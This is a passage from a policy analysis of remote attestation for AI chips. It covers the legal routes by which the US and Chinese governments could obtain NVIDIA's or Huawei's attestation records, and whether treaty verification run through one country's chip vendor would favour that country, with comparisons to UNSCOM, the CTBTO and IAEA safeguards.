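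The second route, conditions on export or sale, changed on 19 November 2026. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, published its remote-access rule that day with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will rent a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

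The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 of them:

12,000,000 / (1,000 × 16) = 750

The law firm WilmerHale considers this limit low. It notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

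The rule requires information about customers and shipments, but not attestation data. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether companies or people from the restricted countries own those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before going ahead. WilmerHale reads this more strictly, to mean that the exporter is presumed to know of a violation.

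Suppliers that use an exemption for US-headquartered companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also file a monthly report. It covers the parties and their parent companies, the destination, any other end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS could learn from the report that a supplier had sent 8,000 chips to a site in Malaysia, but it would need something like an attestation log to find out whether those chips were still in use a year later.

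An attestation log would reveal more when combined with records from the new customer checks. The log identifies chips but often not the people renting them, and the checks identify those people without identifying the chips. An exporter such as NVIDIA could hold both kinds of record for the same data centre, and BIS could ask for both.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls. It had also supported a bill to extend its powers, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS had the authority to impose every part of the rule. NVIDIA has said it will comply, and Martin reports that it has asked Congress to authorise the rule by statute. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still amend the rule.

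### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act could go further, because it concerns the chips themselves. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

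On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the act in the final defence package, according to Eastland's sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package before the act could become law, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

How much data the act would require has varied between versions:

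- As introduced, the bill would have let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's current location and end user, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The department could have required licence holders to supply the information.
- Under the version that the House committee approved, exporters might have to use on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). "Legal attestations" here are sworn statements by companies, not signed reports from chips. Companies that make, sell or transfer advanced chips without needing a licence would have to give the department information on request.
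- In June 2026 Huizenga, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed starting with an assessment of which mechanisms could verify chips reliably.
- The version cleared in December would direct the department to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", in Eastland's words.

The register in the original bill comes closest to an attestation log, and a vendor's log would be an obvious way to fill it in. If the department instead accepted audits and sworn statements, it might receive no data from the chips. The final choice may depend on cost. According to Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, CSET found in September that the cheapest option was a system in which chips signal their position when they connect. MIT Technology Review also considered this option the hardest to evade.

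The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements but never put this in writing. NVIDIA has not confirmed his account.

The act would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. Operators can currently avoid a vendor's online service by checking attestations locally, but they might not be able to avoid a licence check.

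### Subpoenas and warrants

Existing law lets US agencies ask NVIDIA for records it already holds. For suspected smuggling, the most direct power is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department inspect and subpoena the records of anyone subject to the act. The department can issue a subpoena without a judge's approval, but it would need a court to enforce the subpoena if the company refused.

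Export regulations also require companies to keep records of controlled transactions for five years. A routine attestation log is probably not one of these records, because the chip may attest years after the sale. If so, NVIDIA could delete the log unless an agency had asked for it. Once an agency had asked, the regulations would forbid NVIDIA to destroy the log without the agency's permission, despite its promise to delete data it no longer needs.

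Criminal investigators can use the Stored Communications Act, which limits voluntary sharing but also sets out how the government can compel disclosure. The act covers companies that let users send communications and companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services". NVIDIA's service plausibly fits the second description because it processes evidence that customers submit. But Congress may not have had this kind of service in mind, since customers use it to check hardware rather than to store or process their own files.

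If the act applies, investigators need stronger legal grounds for more sensitive data:

1. A subpoena is enough for basic account details, which include the customer's name, connection times and network addresses.
2. For other records about a customer, investigators need a court order. They must give specific facts to show that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation.
3. For the contents of communications, they generally need a warrant based on probable cause.

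The account behind an API key and the times of its requests would fall under the first step. The chip's certificate is harder to classify. It arrives inside the evidence, which suggests it is content, but NVIDIA could also extract it and store it as a record about the customer.

Since the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider that receives one of these demands must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever it stores the data. Congress passed the Act while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's refusal to hand over emails stored in Ireland. Under the Act, NVIDIA could move its attestation logs to Singapore without changing what a US court could order it to produce.

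NVIDIA wouldn't gain much protection if a court decided that the act did not cover its service. Prosecutors could use an ordinary grand jury subpoena instead, and US courts have long required companies to produce business records they control abroad. The customer might even lose protection, because investigators would no longer need a warrant for the evidence.

Investigators using these powers must connect their request to a suspected offence, so the powers suit an investigation of particular chips or companies but are poorly suited to a general survey of a rival country's AI capacity.

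### Foreign-intelligence surveillance

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has no such requirement. It lets US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States and compel American companies to help. A special court approves the general procedures each year but does not approve each target. The target can be a company or a foreign government, and the agencies can seek information relevant to national security. A count of the AI chips in a Chinese company's overseas data centres could easily qualify.

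The law applies to "electronic communication service providers". The definition includes the processing services covered by the Stored Communications Act, and in 2024 Congress extended it to most businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. NVIDIA probably falls within it, as does AWS, whose infrastructure handles some of the traffic to NVIDIA's attestation services.

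How much of an attestation log the agencies could get this way is less certain. An operator's request to NVIDIA is a communication, and the operator is a party to it. But a table that NVIDIA later compiled from thousands of requests would be the company's own record, which Section 702 is not obviously designed to reach. Agencies normally find a target's messages using an identifier such as an email address. Whether they would use an API key or a data centre's IP address the same way is not public.

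The 2024 law extended Section 702 only until April 2026. Any collection since then has needed either a further extension from Congress or a court authorisation issued before the deadline, which can remain in force until it expires. The government can require NVIDIA to keep a Section 702 directive secret from its customers.

### Covert access and breaches

A government can also collect information without asking the vendor. The Tribune's *Smear campaign against China* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that US agencies electronically surveilled a Megaspeed executive because they suspected the company of smuggling chips. The account does not mention attestation records, but it shows that US intelligence was willing to put effort into finding out where NVIDIA's chips had gone.

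The same reports alleged that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited the executive, who was close to NVIDIA's chief executive. China's foreign ministry called them "groundless speculation". NVIDIA's board said it had no reason to believe that the company's secrets had been compromised.

Governments other than the vendor's own can obtain records through breaches. In 2023 hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used a stolen signing key to read the email of US officials, including some at the Commerce Department. In 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ stole employees' passwords and company files from NVIDIA. Neither attack is known to have involved attestation logs. But anyone who copied such a log would get all the history in it, so the longer a vendor keeps records, the more a breach could reveal about an operator.

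### A Chinese vendor

A Chinese company that ran an attestation service would also have to help its government. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help, and the law does not require court approval. The Data Security Law of 2021 adds a duty to cooperate when security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes.

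Chinese officials and Huawei, the country's leading maker of AI chips, have denied that the law requires companies to spy abroad or install backdoors. Lawyers disagree about how far it applies outside China. This dispute matters less for an attestation service than for telephone networks, because the company would already have the records on its servers in China.

Article 36 of the Data Security Law also forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. If a US agency demanded attestation records that Huawei stored in China, the company would need the Chinese government's permission to comply. The law would therefore give a Chinese vendor's foreign customers some protection against demands from other governments, but not against demands from China's.

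Article 36 also affects Chinese operators of American chips. An operator in Shanghai that attests through NVIDIA's service is sending data to a company, so the article does not obviously apply. It would apply much more clearly if the operator gave the same records to BIS auditors. Separate rules require a security review before some organisations export "important data", a category that Chinese regulators define for each sector. If that category included inventories of AI chips, sending evidence to NVIDIA could need approval too. Once NVIDIA has a copy in the United States, China can punish the operator for sending it but can't prevent a US court from ordering NVIDIA to disclose it.

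Huawei's attestation software does not have to send records to Huawei. For example, kunpengsecl, an open-source project for Huawei's Kunpeng server processors, includes an attestation server that customers can run themselves. The customer then holds the log, and a Chinese agency that wanted it would have to get it from the customer. But Kunpeng chips are CPUs, not AI accelerators. An online service for Huawei's Ascend AI chips would raise the same questions as NVIDIA's, starting with whether the evidence identifies each chip and how long Huawei keeps it.

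### China's inquiry into the H20

China has already objected to the idea that American chips might send out information about their owners. On 31 July 2025, its Internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over possible security risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. The Chinese government was concerned about US proposals to require tracking and positioning functions in exported chips, according to BusinessLive's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025).

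NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August it followed up with a blog post in English and Chinese entitled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." The post was also meant to persuade policymakers in Washington to drop the idea of kill switches.

NVIDIA's denial of backdoors and spyware concerns hidden access. A backdoor is a secret way around a system's security controls, and spyware collects information without the user's knowledge. NVIDIA discloses what its attestation service collects, so the service is neither, and the denial can be true even though the service collects information that identifies individual chips.

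A backdoor and the open collection also call for different precautions. Chinese engineers looking for a backdoor would have to examine the chip and its firmware, and could never be sure they had found everything. An operator can avoid the open collection by checking attestations entirely from stored copies or by blocking the connection to NVIDIA, unless an export condition or a customer requires the online service.

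China's later statements have been more general. On 17 November 2026, two days after BIS announced the remote-access rule, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of abusing export controls and called them "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Beijing does not appear to have responded specifically to NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence announcement later that month.

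### Do contracts and reputation restrain disclosure?

Supporters of tracking argue that the law can limit what companies disclose. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argues that under the Chip Security Act, companies would only have to detect and report suspected diversion, not surrender proprietary or customer data. It adds that a check based on network delay can confirm a chip's location without sending anything else. That reasonably describes a narrow reporting duty, but the version of the bill that the Congressional Budget Office analysed also let the Commerce Department request information from companies, so the limit would depend on how broadly the department used that power.

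A contract can forbid a vendor to hand over records voluntarily, and the customer could sue if the vendor did, but a contract can't release the vendor from a subpoena. Customers can usually obtain, at most, a promise that the vendor will challenge demands it considers unlawful, disclose no more than it must, and warn the customer when the law allows. NVIDIA makes no such promise in its privacy notice or its published research terms.

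Reputation gives NVIDIA a stronger reason for restraint, since foreign customers may buy elsewhere if they think its services report to the US government. NVIDIA made this argument itself in August 2025, when it warned that backdoors would "fracture trust in US technology". But fifteen months later, under pressure over smuggling, it announced compulsory monitoring for some foreign customers anyway.

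NVIDIA also has less business to lose in China than it once did. Eastland reports that NVIDIA earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October, but has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling the H200 there. Customers in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia probably now have more influence over its disclosure policy than Chinese customers.

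A short, fixed retention period would protect operators better than a general promise of confidentiality. If NVIDIA deleted device identifiers after 30 days, a subpoena in June could not obtain those collected in January. An agency could still order the company to keep new identifiers, but it could not reconstruct how an operator's fleet had grown over the previous several years.

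## Would treaty verification through one country's vendor favour that country?

Any agreement to limit AI chips would need someone to check what the parties declare. If an inspectorate did this by sending evidence to NVIDIA's service, NVIDIA would hold records on every party that uses its chips, and only the US government could legally compel the company to hand them over in secret. That would favour the United States, but how much depends on what American agencies would know anyway, whose chips the other parties use, and how much the requests reveal about the inspectorate's plans.

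### What the home government would already know

The treaty itself would produce much of the information. Baker and colleagues propose that organisations declare which large clusters they own and what they use them for. The researchers consider the ownership declarations less sensitive, because the declarations of use would include AI models and algorithms. They accept that an adversary could pick military targets from a list of data centres, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

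Any advantage to the United States depends on who reads the declarations. If every party receives them all, the United States has its rival's chip count before any chip attests, and NVIDIA's records mostly confirm it. If only the inspectorate reads them, the US government could learn from NVIDIA's records a count that the parties had agreed to keep from one another.

American agencies also have sources outside the treaty. Sales and licence records show how many chips NVIDIA shipped and to whom, although Monfared and colleagues note that a vendor cannot see how its customers use the chips after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, adds customs data, electricity consumption and infrared images that can reveal a data centre by its heat.

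Electricity use gives only a rough count of the chips at a site. If each GPU takes 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a site that draws 14 megawatts has about 10,000 GPUs. But 7,000 newer chips that take 2 kilowatts each would draw the same amount.

| Question | Without attestation records | What the records add |
|---|---|---|
| Does a particular chip exist? | Serial numbers in sales records and declarations, which inspectors can check on site | A signed reply from the chip |
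| Is the count current? | Declarations, which are correct at best on the day of filing, and images of buildings | A new count whenever the chips attest |
| Have chips moved? | Declared transfers and site visits | A known certificate arriving from a new network, although a proxy can hide a move or suggest a false one |
| What are the chips doing? | Power readings and cloud providers' billing records | Hints from the timing of requests |
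| Do two operators have undeclared links? | Company registers and ordinary intelligence work | The same chips under two accounts, or two companies' chips behind one gateway |

The records add the least new information about what the chips are doing. According to Ansari, cloud providers already collect chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. Software trained on such readings has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, although nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

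Undeclared links between organisations are harder to find by other means. Suppose a civilian company declares 2,000 chips and a military institute declares none. Six months later, 300 of the company's certificates arrive from the institute's network. The company may have sold the chips, lent them or rented them out, but an investigator can now ask about a link that no satellite image could have revealed. This works only if the institute checks its chips online, and an institute with something to hide would probably avoid that.

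A government that already has a fair idea of the total therefore mainly gains precision, dates and the identities of individual chips.

### A rival with imported American chips

Suppose the United States and China each agree to cap their AI chips, both use NVIDIA's, and the inspectorate sends all the evidence to NVIDIA's service. NVIDIA then receives the certificates, dates and firmware versions for both countries' chips. The US government could obtain both sets of records and so gain intelligence from the inspections. China would have accepted identical inspections, but it could obtain neither set and would depend on what the inspectorate chose to report.

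China would also have reason to doubt the results, because an American company would be vouching for American chips in American data centres. If a US operator secretly moved 500 declared chips to a hidden site, software at the declared site could answer challenges in their place, provided NVIDIA had kept copies of the chips' keys or issued certificates for extra keys. Nothing suggests that NVIDIA has done either, but a signed report couldn't rule it out.

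Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat from a hostile state. Even a capable state could not economically tamper with thousands of chips one at a time, but a backdoor added during design or manufacture would be in every chip of a production run.

This case covers a shrinking share of the chips in China, because NVIDIA has stopped selling its H200 there. It still applies to the NVIDIA chips that Chinese companies already own and to those they rent or operate in other countries.

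### A rival with its own chips

If China instead runs Huawei's chips and the inspectorate sends the chips' attestation evidence to a service run by Huawei, the US government would get no records of those chips from NVIDIA. The Chinese government could get Huawei's records, but it can already order Chinese companies to report how many chips they have. Neither country would gain much intelligence about the other.

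The results would be harder to trust, however, because each vendor would be certifying its own country's compliance, and that country's government would have the motive and the legal power to influence the vendor. Both countries would have to trust the other side's vendor, whereas in the first case only China has to.

Few real fleets would fit this case exactly. A Chinese data centre might have 6,000 Huawei chips and 4,000 NVIDIA chips. The US government could get the NVIDIA count from the company's records and, if the treaty gave all parties the site's total, subtract to find the number of Huawei chips. NVIDIA's chips are also in many more countries than Huawei's, so the US government would learn much more about the rest of the world than the Chinese government would.

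### A country that makes no AI chips

Malaysia has large data centres but no AI chip vendor. If all its chips came from NVIDIA, the US government could obtain records on every chip the inspectorate checked there, while Malaysia could obtain none on American chips. If Malaysian operators also bought from Huawei, the Chinese government could obtain records on the Huawei chips. Malaysia could order local operators to report to it, but it would have nothing to trade for information about the US or China.

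Treaty verification might add little exposure for cloud providers that have to run Fleet Intelligence, which gives NVIDIA more detailed data than an inspectorate would send. But a treaty could also cover universities, manufacturers and government agencies that buy chips for their own use.

A country in this position might find it hard to refuse, because it depends on the vendor's country for its next chips. Ansari expects importing states to resist mechanisms that give chip-producing states leverage over them. That objection mainly concerns remote disablement, where a vendor or government could stop a chip from working. An attestation record can't do that, but a vendor or government could use it when deciding whether to refuse future sales.

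Malaysia might still gain from the treaty. Its government already wants to know who buys NVIDIA's GPUs, and an inspectorate that reported to host governments could tell it which foreign companies operate chips on its territory and how many chips each one operates.

### Could the vendor warn its own side?

If an inspectorate forwards evidence from its own offices, NVIDIA could also recognise the inspectorate's address or account and learn which chips the inspectors had checked, when, and with what result.

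A vendor could warn an operator about an inspection while the inspectors are still preparing for it. Inspectors who expect to work without an Internet connection might download the revocation status of their chosen chips before they travel, and each query they send to NVIDIA's service identifies a certificate. If 300 queries on a Monday all concerned chips at one site in Texas, NVIDIA could warn the operator to expect an inspection. A warning would be useless once a check had begun, because the operator's server relays the challenge to the chip, so the operator knows about it before the vendor does.

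Suppose that this operator has declared 10,000 chips but has secretly moved 100 of them elsewhere. Inspectors pick 300 of the declared chips at random and ask to see each one. The chance that at least one is missing is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

A typical sample would include about three of the missing chips. An operator who knew the sample list two days in advance would only have to bring those three back. The inspectors would find every chip they asked for, and the other 97 would stay hidden.

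After a few years, past requests would also show NVIDIA which sites the inspectorate visits most, how it chooses chips and how quickly it follows up a failed check. If the inspectorate suddenly began to check one Chinese company every week, NVIDIA could infer that the company was under suspicion. The suspicion might have come from a whistleblower, who could be in danger if anyone noticed the change.

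Who benefits depends on which vendor's chips are inspected. If both countries use NVIDIA's service, American operators could receive warnings but Chinese operators could not. If each country uses its own vendor, operators in both countries could receive warnings. Neither country would then have an advantage, but the inspections would be less likely to catch violators.

No vendor is known to have given such a warning, since no treaty inspectorate yet exists for AI chips. A warning would also be hard to prove, because it could be a single phone call. Nuclear inspectors take surprise seriously for the same reason. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, can make some inspections unannounced. At certain uranium enrichment plants, its inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls within two hours of asking.

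### The trade-off between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains how monitoring can prevent an agreement that both sides would otherwise want. A state needs to see enough of what a rival is doing to be sure that the rival is complying, but what it sees may also help it win a war or an arms race against that rival.

Their model has two states. State B could arm, and state A wants to monitor it. B will comply if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it would gain. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, the condition is:

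[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

- λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds.
- τ is the chance that monitoring reveals an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the most that A can offer B for complying, which is the value the deal creates compared with the punishment for cheating.
- G is what B would gain from its new weapons, compared with being punished.
- k is the cost of the attempt.

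The term in square brackets is the chance that B loses its reward. B loses it if the arming succeeds, because A will then notice the new weapons, or if the arming fails and A detects the attempt.

In an invented example, λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. B expects to gain 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5 by cheating. The deal deters B only if (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 10 is at least 5, so monitoring must reveal at least 44% of attempts. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

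There is also a maximum level of monitoring, the security requirement. The more A sees, the better it would do in a conflict, and at some point it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If that point is at 60%, any level from 44% to 60% can support an agreement. If it is at 30%, no level can, even though both states would be better off with a deal.

Attestation through A's vendor tends to lower the maximum without changing the minimum. The inspectorate needs to know whether each declared chip is genuine and present. A's government could also obtain firmware versions, the grouping of chips into machines and a history of requests. Some of this might help detect cheating, but B would give up much of its security for information that the agreement doesn't need.

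Coe and Vaynman say that a third party could in principle remove the trade-off by inspecting B and telling A only whether B had complied. States may still refuse if they fear that an adversary has penetrated the third party. If an inspectorate forwarded evidence to NVIDIA, the United States would not need to penetrate the inspectorate, because an American company would receive the information as part of the normal procedure.

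The negotiations over intermediate-range nuclear missiles show how much an inspection's design can matter. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. American officials then concluded they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The US later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. The two countries signed a treaty in 1987.

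The model also suggests a way a vendor's records could help. Agreements are easier when a state can monitor its rival without the rival's cooperation, as the superpowers could with satellites before their first strategic arms agreement in 1972. The United States might accept fewer inspections in China if NVIDIA's records gave it a reliable view of Chinese chips. But China would have no such view of American chips and would still want inspections in the United States. Chinese operators could also stop using the service, which would end the American view.

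### Does mutual visibility reassure?

Rivals have sometimes benefited from seeing each other's forces. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, New START and three earlier treaties stabilised competition between East and West and made it more predictable. New START, a US–Russian agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, gave each missile and heavy bomber its own identifier. The two governments exchanged lists of these identifiers, which inspectors could compare with the weapons at a base.

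So under New START, nuclear rivals accepted something close to a device certificate for their most important weapons, but each side received the other's list. The treaty is therefore a good argument for a register that all parties can read, and a much weaker one for a log that only one side's vendor holds. The scale also differed, since the treaty allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers, all government-owned, whereas companies own most of the world's millions of AI chips and treat their purchases as commercial secrets.

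Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that B would already have disclosed any information that helps it, so anything more that monitoring reveals can only hurt B. That assumption seems too strong for chip counts. China might want to show that it was below a cap, to discourage an American build-up, but have no credible way to do so without attestation. In that case, China would gain from attestation even if the United States learned its exact chip count.

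A related reply is that chip counts would not help an attacker much. Large data centres are visible from space, and knowing that one has 10,000 chips instead of 9,000 would hardly change a plan to bomb it. This argument is persuasive for big commercial sites that a treaty would list anyway.

It is less persuasive when the true number would reveal a weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty objected to arms inspections because some stocks of war material had become dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Ministers also feared that if France saw the "bareness of the cupboard", it would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A government with fewer working chips than its rivals believe would have a similar reason to avoid an exact count.

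An attestation log also contains more than counts. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, which summarises a talk by Vaynman, notes that monitoring data can reveal other capabilities or targets. Firmware versions, for example, can show which sites have unpatched flaws. If a country has already declared its sites and totals, disclosing firmware versions and inspection plans probably does it more harm than disclosing the count.

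Whether states reach agreement depends on more than this trade-off. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make rivals more willing to sign. Rivals that previously relied on informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception may take a calculated risk on intensive verification. A government that expected deception might therefore accept some exposure through a foreign vendor if the alternative were no agreement.

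### UNSCOM in Iraq

The UN's weapons inspections in Iraq are a warning that international verification could serve one member's intelligence agencies. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's prohibited weapons. In January 1999, newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security services. According to the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, the reports said this intelligence had helped the United States choose targets for air strikes the previous month.

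Gellman's *UNSCOM colluded with US* reported that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had obtained what he considered convincing evidence that UNSCOM inspectors had helped with American eavesdropping. His spokesman rejected this account of Annan's views in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999). UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, said his team had "absolutely not" facilitated spying, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999).

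In March, Gellman (1999) reported a second operation, which UNSCOM had not known about. Over three years, US intelligence services had placed agents and equipment in the inspection teams to listen to the Iraqi military. American technicians had hidden extra antennas in monitoring equipment that they installed and operated, as described in the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The antennas picked up microwave transmissions between commanders and their units, which had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task. A White House spokesman admitted that the US had gathered intelligence but said that it was all in support of UNSCOM, and he would not discuss whether UNSCOM knew, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

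The second operation is more like attestation through a vendor. One country supplied equipment that the inspectors needed, which also gave that country information the inspectors had not asked for. The UN replaced UNSCOM at the end of 1999 with a commission that employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments.

Coe and Vaynman show how fear of spying damaged inspections in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct visits to Saddam's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the programmes and also protected Saddam. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons. An operator that refused to send evidence to NVIDIA could face the same problem, since inspectors might not be able to tell whether it was hiding chips or protecting ordinary secrets.

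The comparison with Iraq is weak in other respects. Iraq had lost a war, the Security Council had imposed the inspections, and the United States was trying to overthrow the government. Information about Saddam's guards could have got him killed, and chip certificates carry no comparable danger. Operators can also see what they send to an attestation service and object to it before a treaty is signed, which Iraq could not do with hidden antennas.

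### The test-ban organisation

The organisation set up under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty deals with one-sided access by giving every member the same data. Its stations around the world monitor for explosions underground, in the sea and in the atmosphere, and send their readings to an International Data Centre in Vienna. Each member decides for itself what the data shows.

The treaty text published by the CTBTO makes that data centre part of the organisation's own secretariat, so no member's company or government runs it. The secretariat had 340 staff from 92 countries in July 2025 (CTBTO, 2025). The data centre already operates provisionally, although the treaty has not entered into force.

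Equal access to data doesn't give every country an equal ability to use it. The CTBTO runs a programme to give all 187 signatories the capacity to obtain and analyse readings from its monitoring stations (CTBTO, 2026). Countries would also differ in how much they could learn from a shared attestation log. The United States and China could combine it with satellite images and intercepted communications, while a small country might only be able to count the entries.

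The larger difference is that a seismic station mostly records earthquakes and seldom reveals its host country's secrets, while an attestation log would describe each member's data centres chip by chip. If an AI treaty organisation shared such a log with all its members, the United States would no longer have a special advantage, but every operator's records would be open to dozens of governments instead of one. Equal sharing would work better for totals by site or country, which most parties might be willing to disclose anyway.

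### Nuclear safeguards

The IAEA, by contrast, keeps most of what it learns confidential. Its standard agreement, in use since the 1970s, requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not pass information from inspections to any government, apart from limited reports to its governing board. A country can reject particular inspectors, and can insist that the agency study especially sensitive designs on the country's premises instead of taking copies away.

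Some suspicion remains despite these rules. Iranian officials have accused the agency of exposing nuclear scientists who were later assassinated, though nobody has independently confirmed this. Still, the rules give a country some control over where its information goes, and if the agency broke them, it would lose the trust of other members.

An AI inspectorate whose staff followed the IAEA's confidentiality rules could still leak information through its choice of verifier. If it used NVIDIA's service, its computers could send NVIDIA the certificates of the chips they were checking. The IAEA mostly avoids this problem because it does its own checking. Its inspectors fix metal seals to containers of nuclear material and later take the seals to Vienna, where agency staff examine them for tampering without involving the company that built the reactor.

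In nuclear inspections, information goes from suppliers to the inspectorate. Countries that have accepted the agency's Additional Protocol, a later and stricter agreement, report their exports of certain nuclear equipment. The agency can compare these reports with what the importing country declares. A chip treaty could use sales records in the same way, without telling the vendor anything about the inspections.

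The comparison fails at the technical level because anyone with suitable instruments can measure a uranium sample's enrichment, but only NVIDIA can say which firmware measurements are correct for its chips or which of its certificates it has revoked. An AI inspectorate would need this information from the vendor even if it did all its own checking. Ansari adds that border officials can detect the radiation from nuclear material, whereas a smuggled chip gives off no similar signal.

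### What proposals for AI treaties say

Researchers who design AI verification have thought carefully about spying, mainly through hardware. For example, Baker and colleagues warn that a hostile party could hide spying functions in the network taps and power sensors that an inspectorate might attach to a rival's chips. They recommend that all parties use the same simple, open designs, oversee manufacturing, take random samples apart, and limit how much data the devices can send out.

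They do not apply an equivalent check to the vendor's service when they list the obstacles to trusting on-chip security. These obstacles include past security failures, untrusted suppliers, physical access by untrusted operators and the difficulty of repairing flawed hardware. They all concern whether a chip's report is reliable, rather than what the company checking it would learn. This fits their definition of confidentiality, which focuses on models, data and code.

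Ansari's review also does not discuss the service's records. It rates remote attestation as achievable in the near term with existing commercial technology, though a version that could withstand a hostile state needs more research. It lists attestation among the tools suited to agreements between two countries that don't fully trust each other. It does not discuss who would run the verifier, even though the most obvious candidate for a US–Chinese agreement today is an American company.

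The review's privacy section covers monitoring workloads and logging what customers do. It mentions one proposal for anonymous signals from chips, and concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are "fundamentally in tension". Its discussion of sovereignty covers control over chips, such as the power to disable them or lock them to a location. A country could have every safeguard against remote disablement and still send a foreign vendor a daily list of its chips.

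The maker of a chip normally decides which system software the chip will accept when it starts up. Baker and colleagues suggest that if a party doesn't trust the maker, it may be possible to revoke the maker's cryptographic key and give that authority to a verifier the parties have chosen. The inspectorate could then approve firmware without asking NVIDIA. But NVIDIA would still have issued the certificates that identify the chips, and unless the parties also replaced its revocation service, the company could continue to see which chips the inspectors were checking.

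## Which designs reduce what the service learns?

NVIDIA could tell a customer whether a chip's certificate is still valid without learning which chip the customer is checking. Companies that issue certificates for software and websites have faced the same privacy problem, and some have stopped answering live revocation queries.

### Revocation queries on Macs and on the web

When someone opens an app on a Mac, the computer may check with Apple whether the developer's certificate is still valid. On 12 November 2020 the server that handles these checks failed, and many people couldn't open their apps for several hours, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020).

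The failure drew attention to what the queries disclosed. MacRumors' *Apple Addresses Privacy Concerns Surrounding App Authentication in macOS* (2020) reported that Jeffrey Paul, in a blog post called "Your Computer Isn't Yours", pointed out that the queries were unencrypted and warned that Internet providers and even the US military might see them. Each query contained the certificate's serial number. According to CryptoHack's *macOS OCSP Disaster*, Apple or an eavesdropper could therefore build a timeline of which developers' apps a person was opening.

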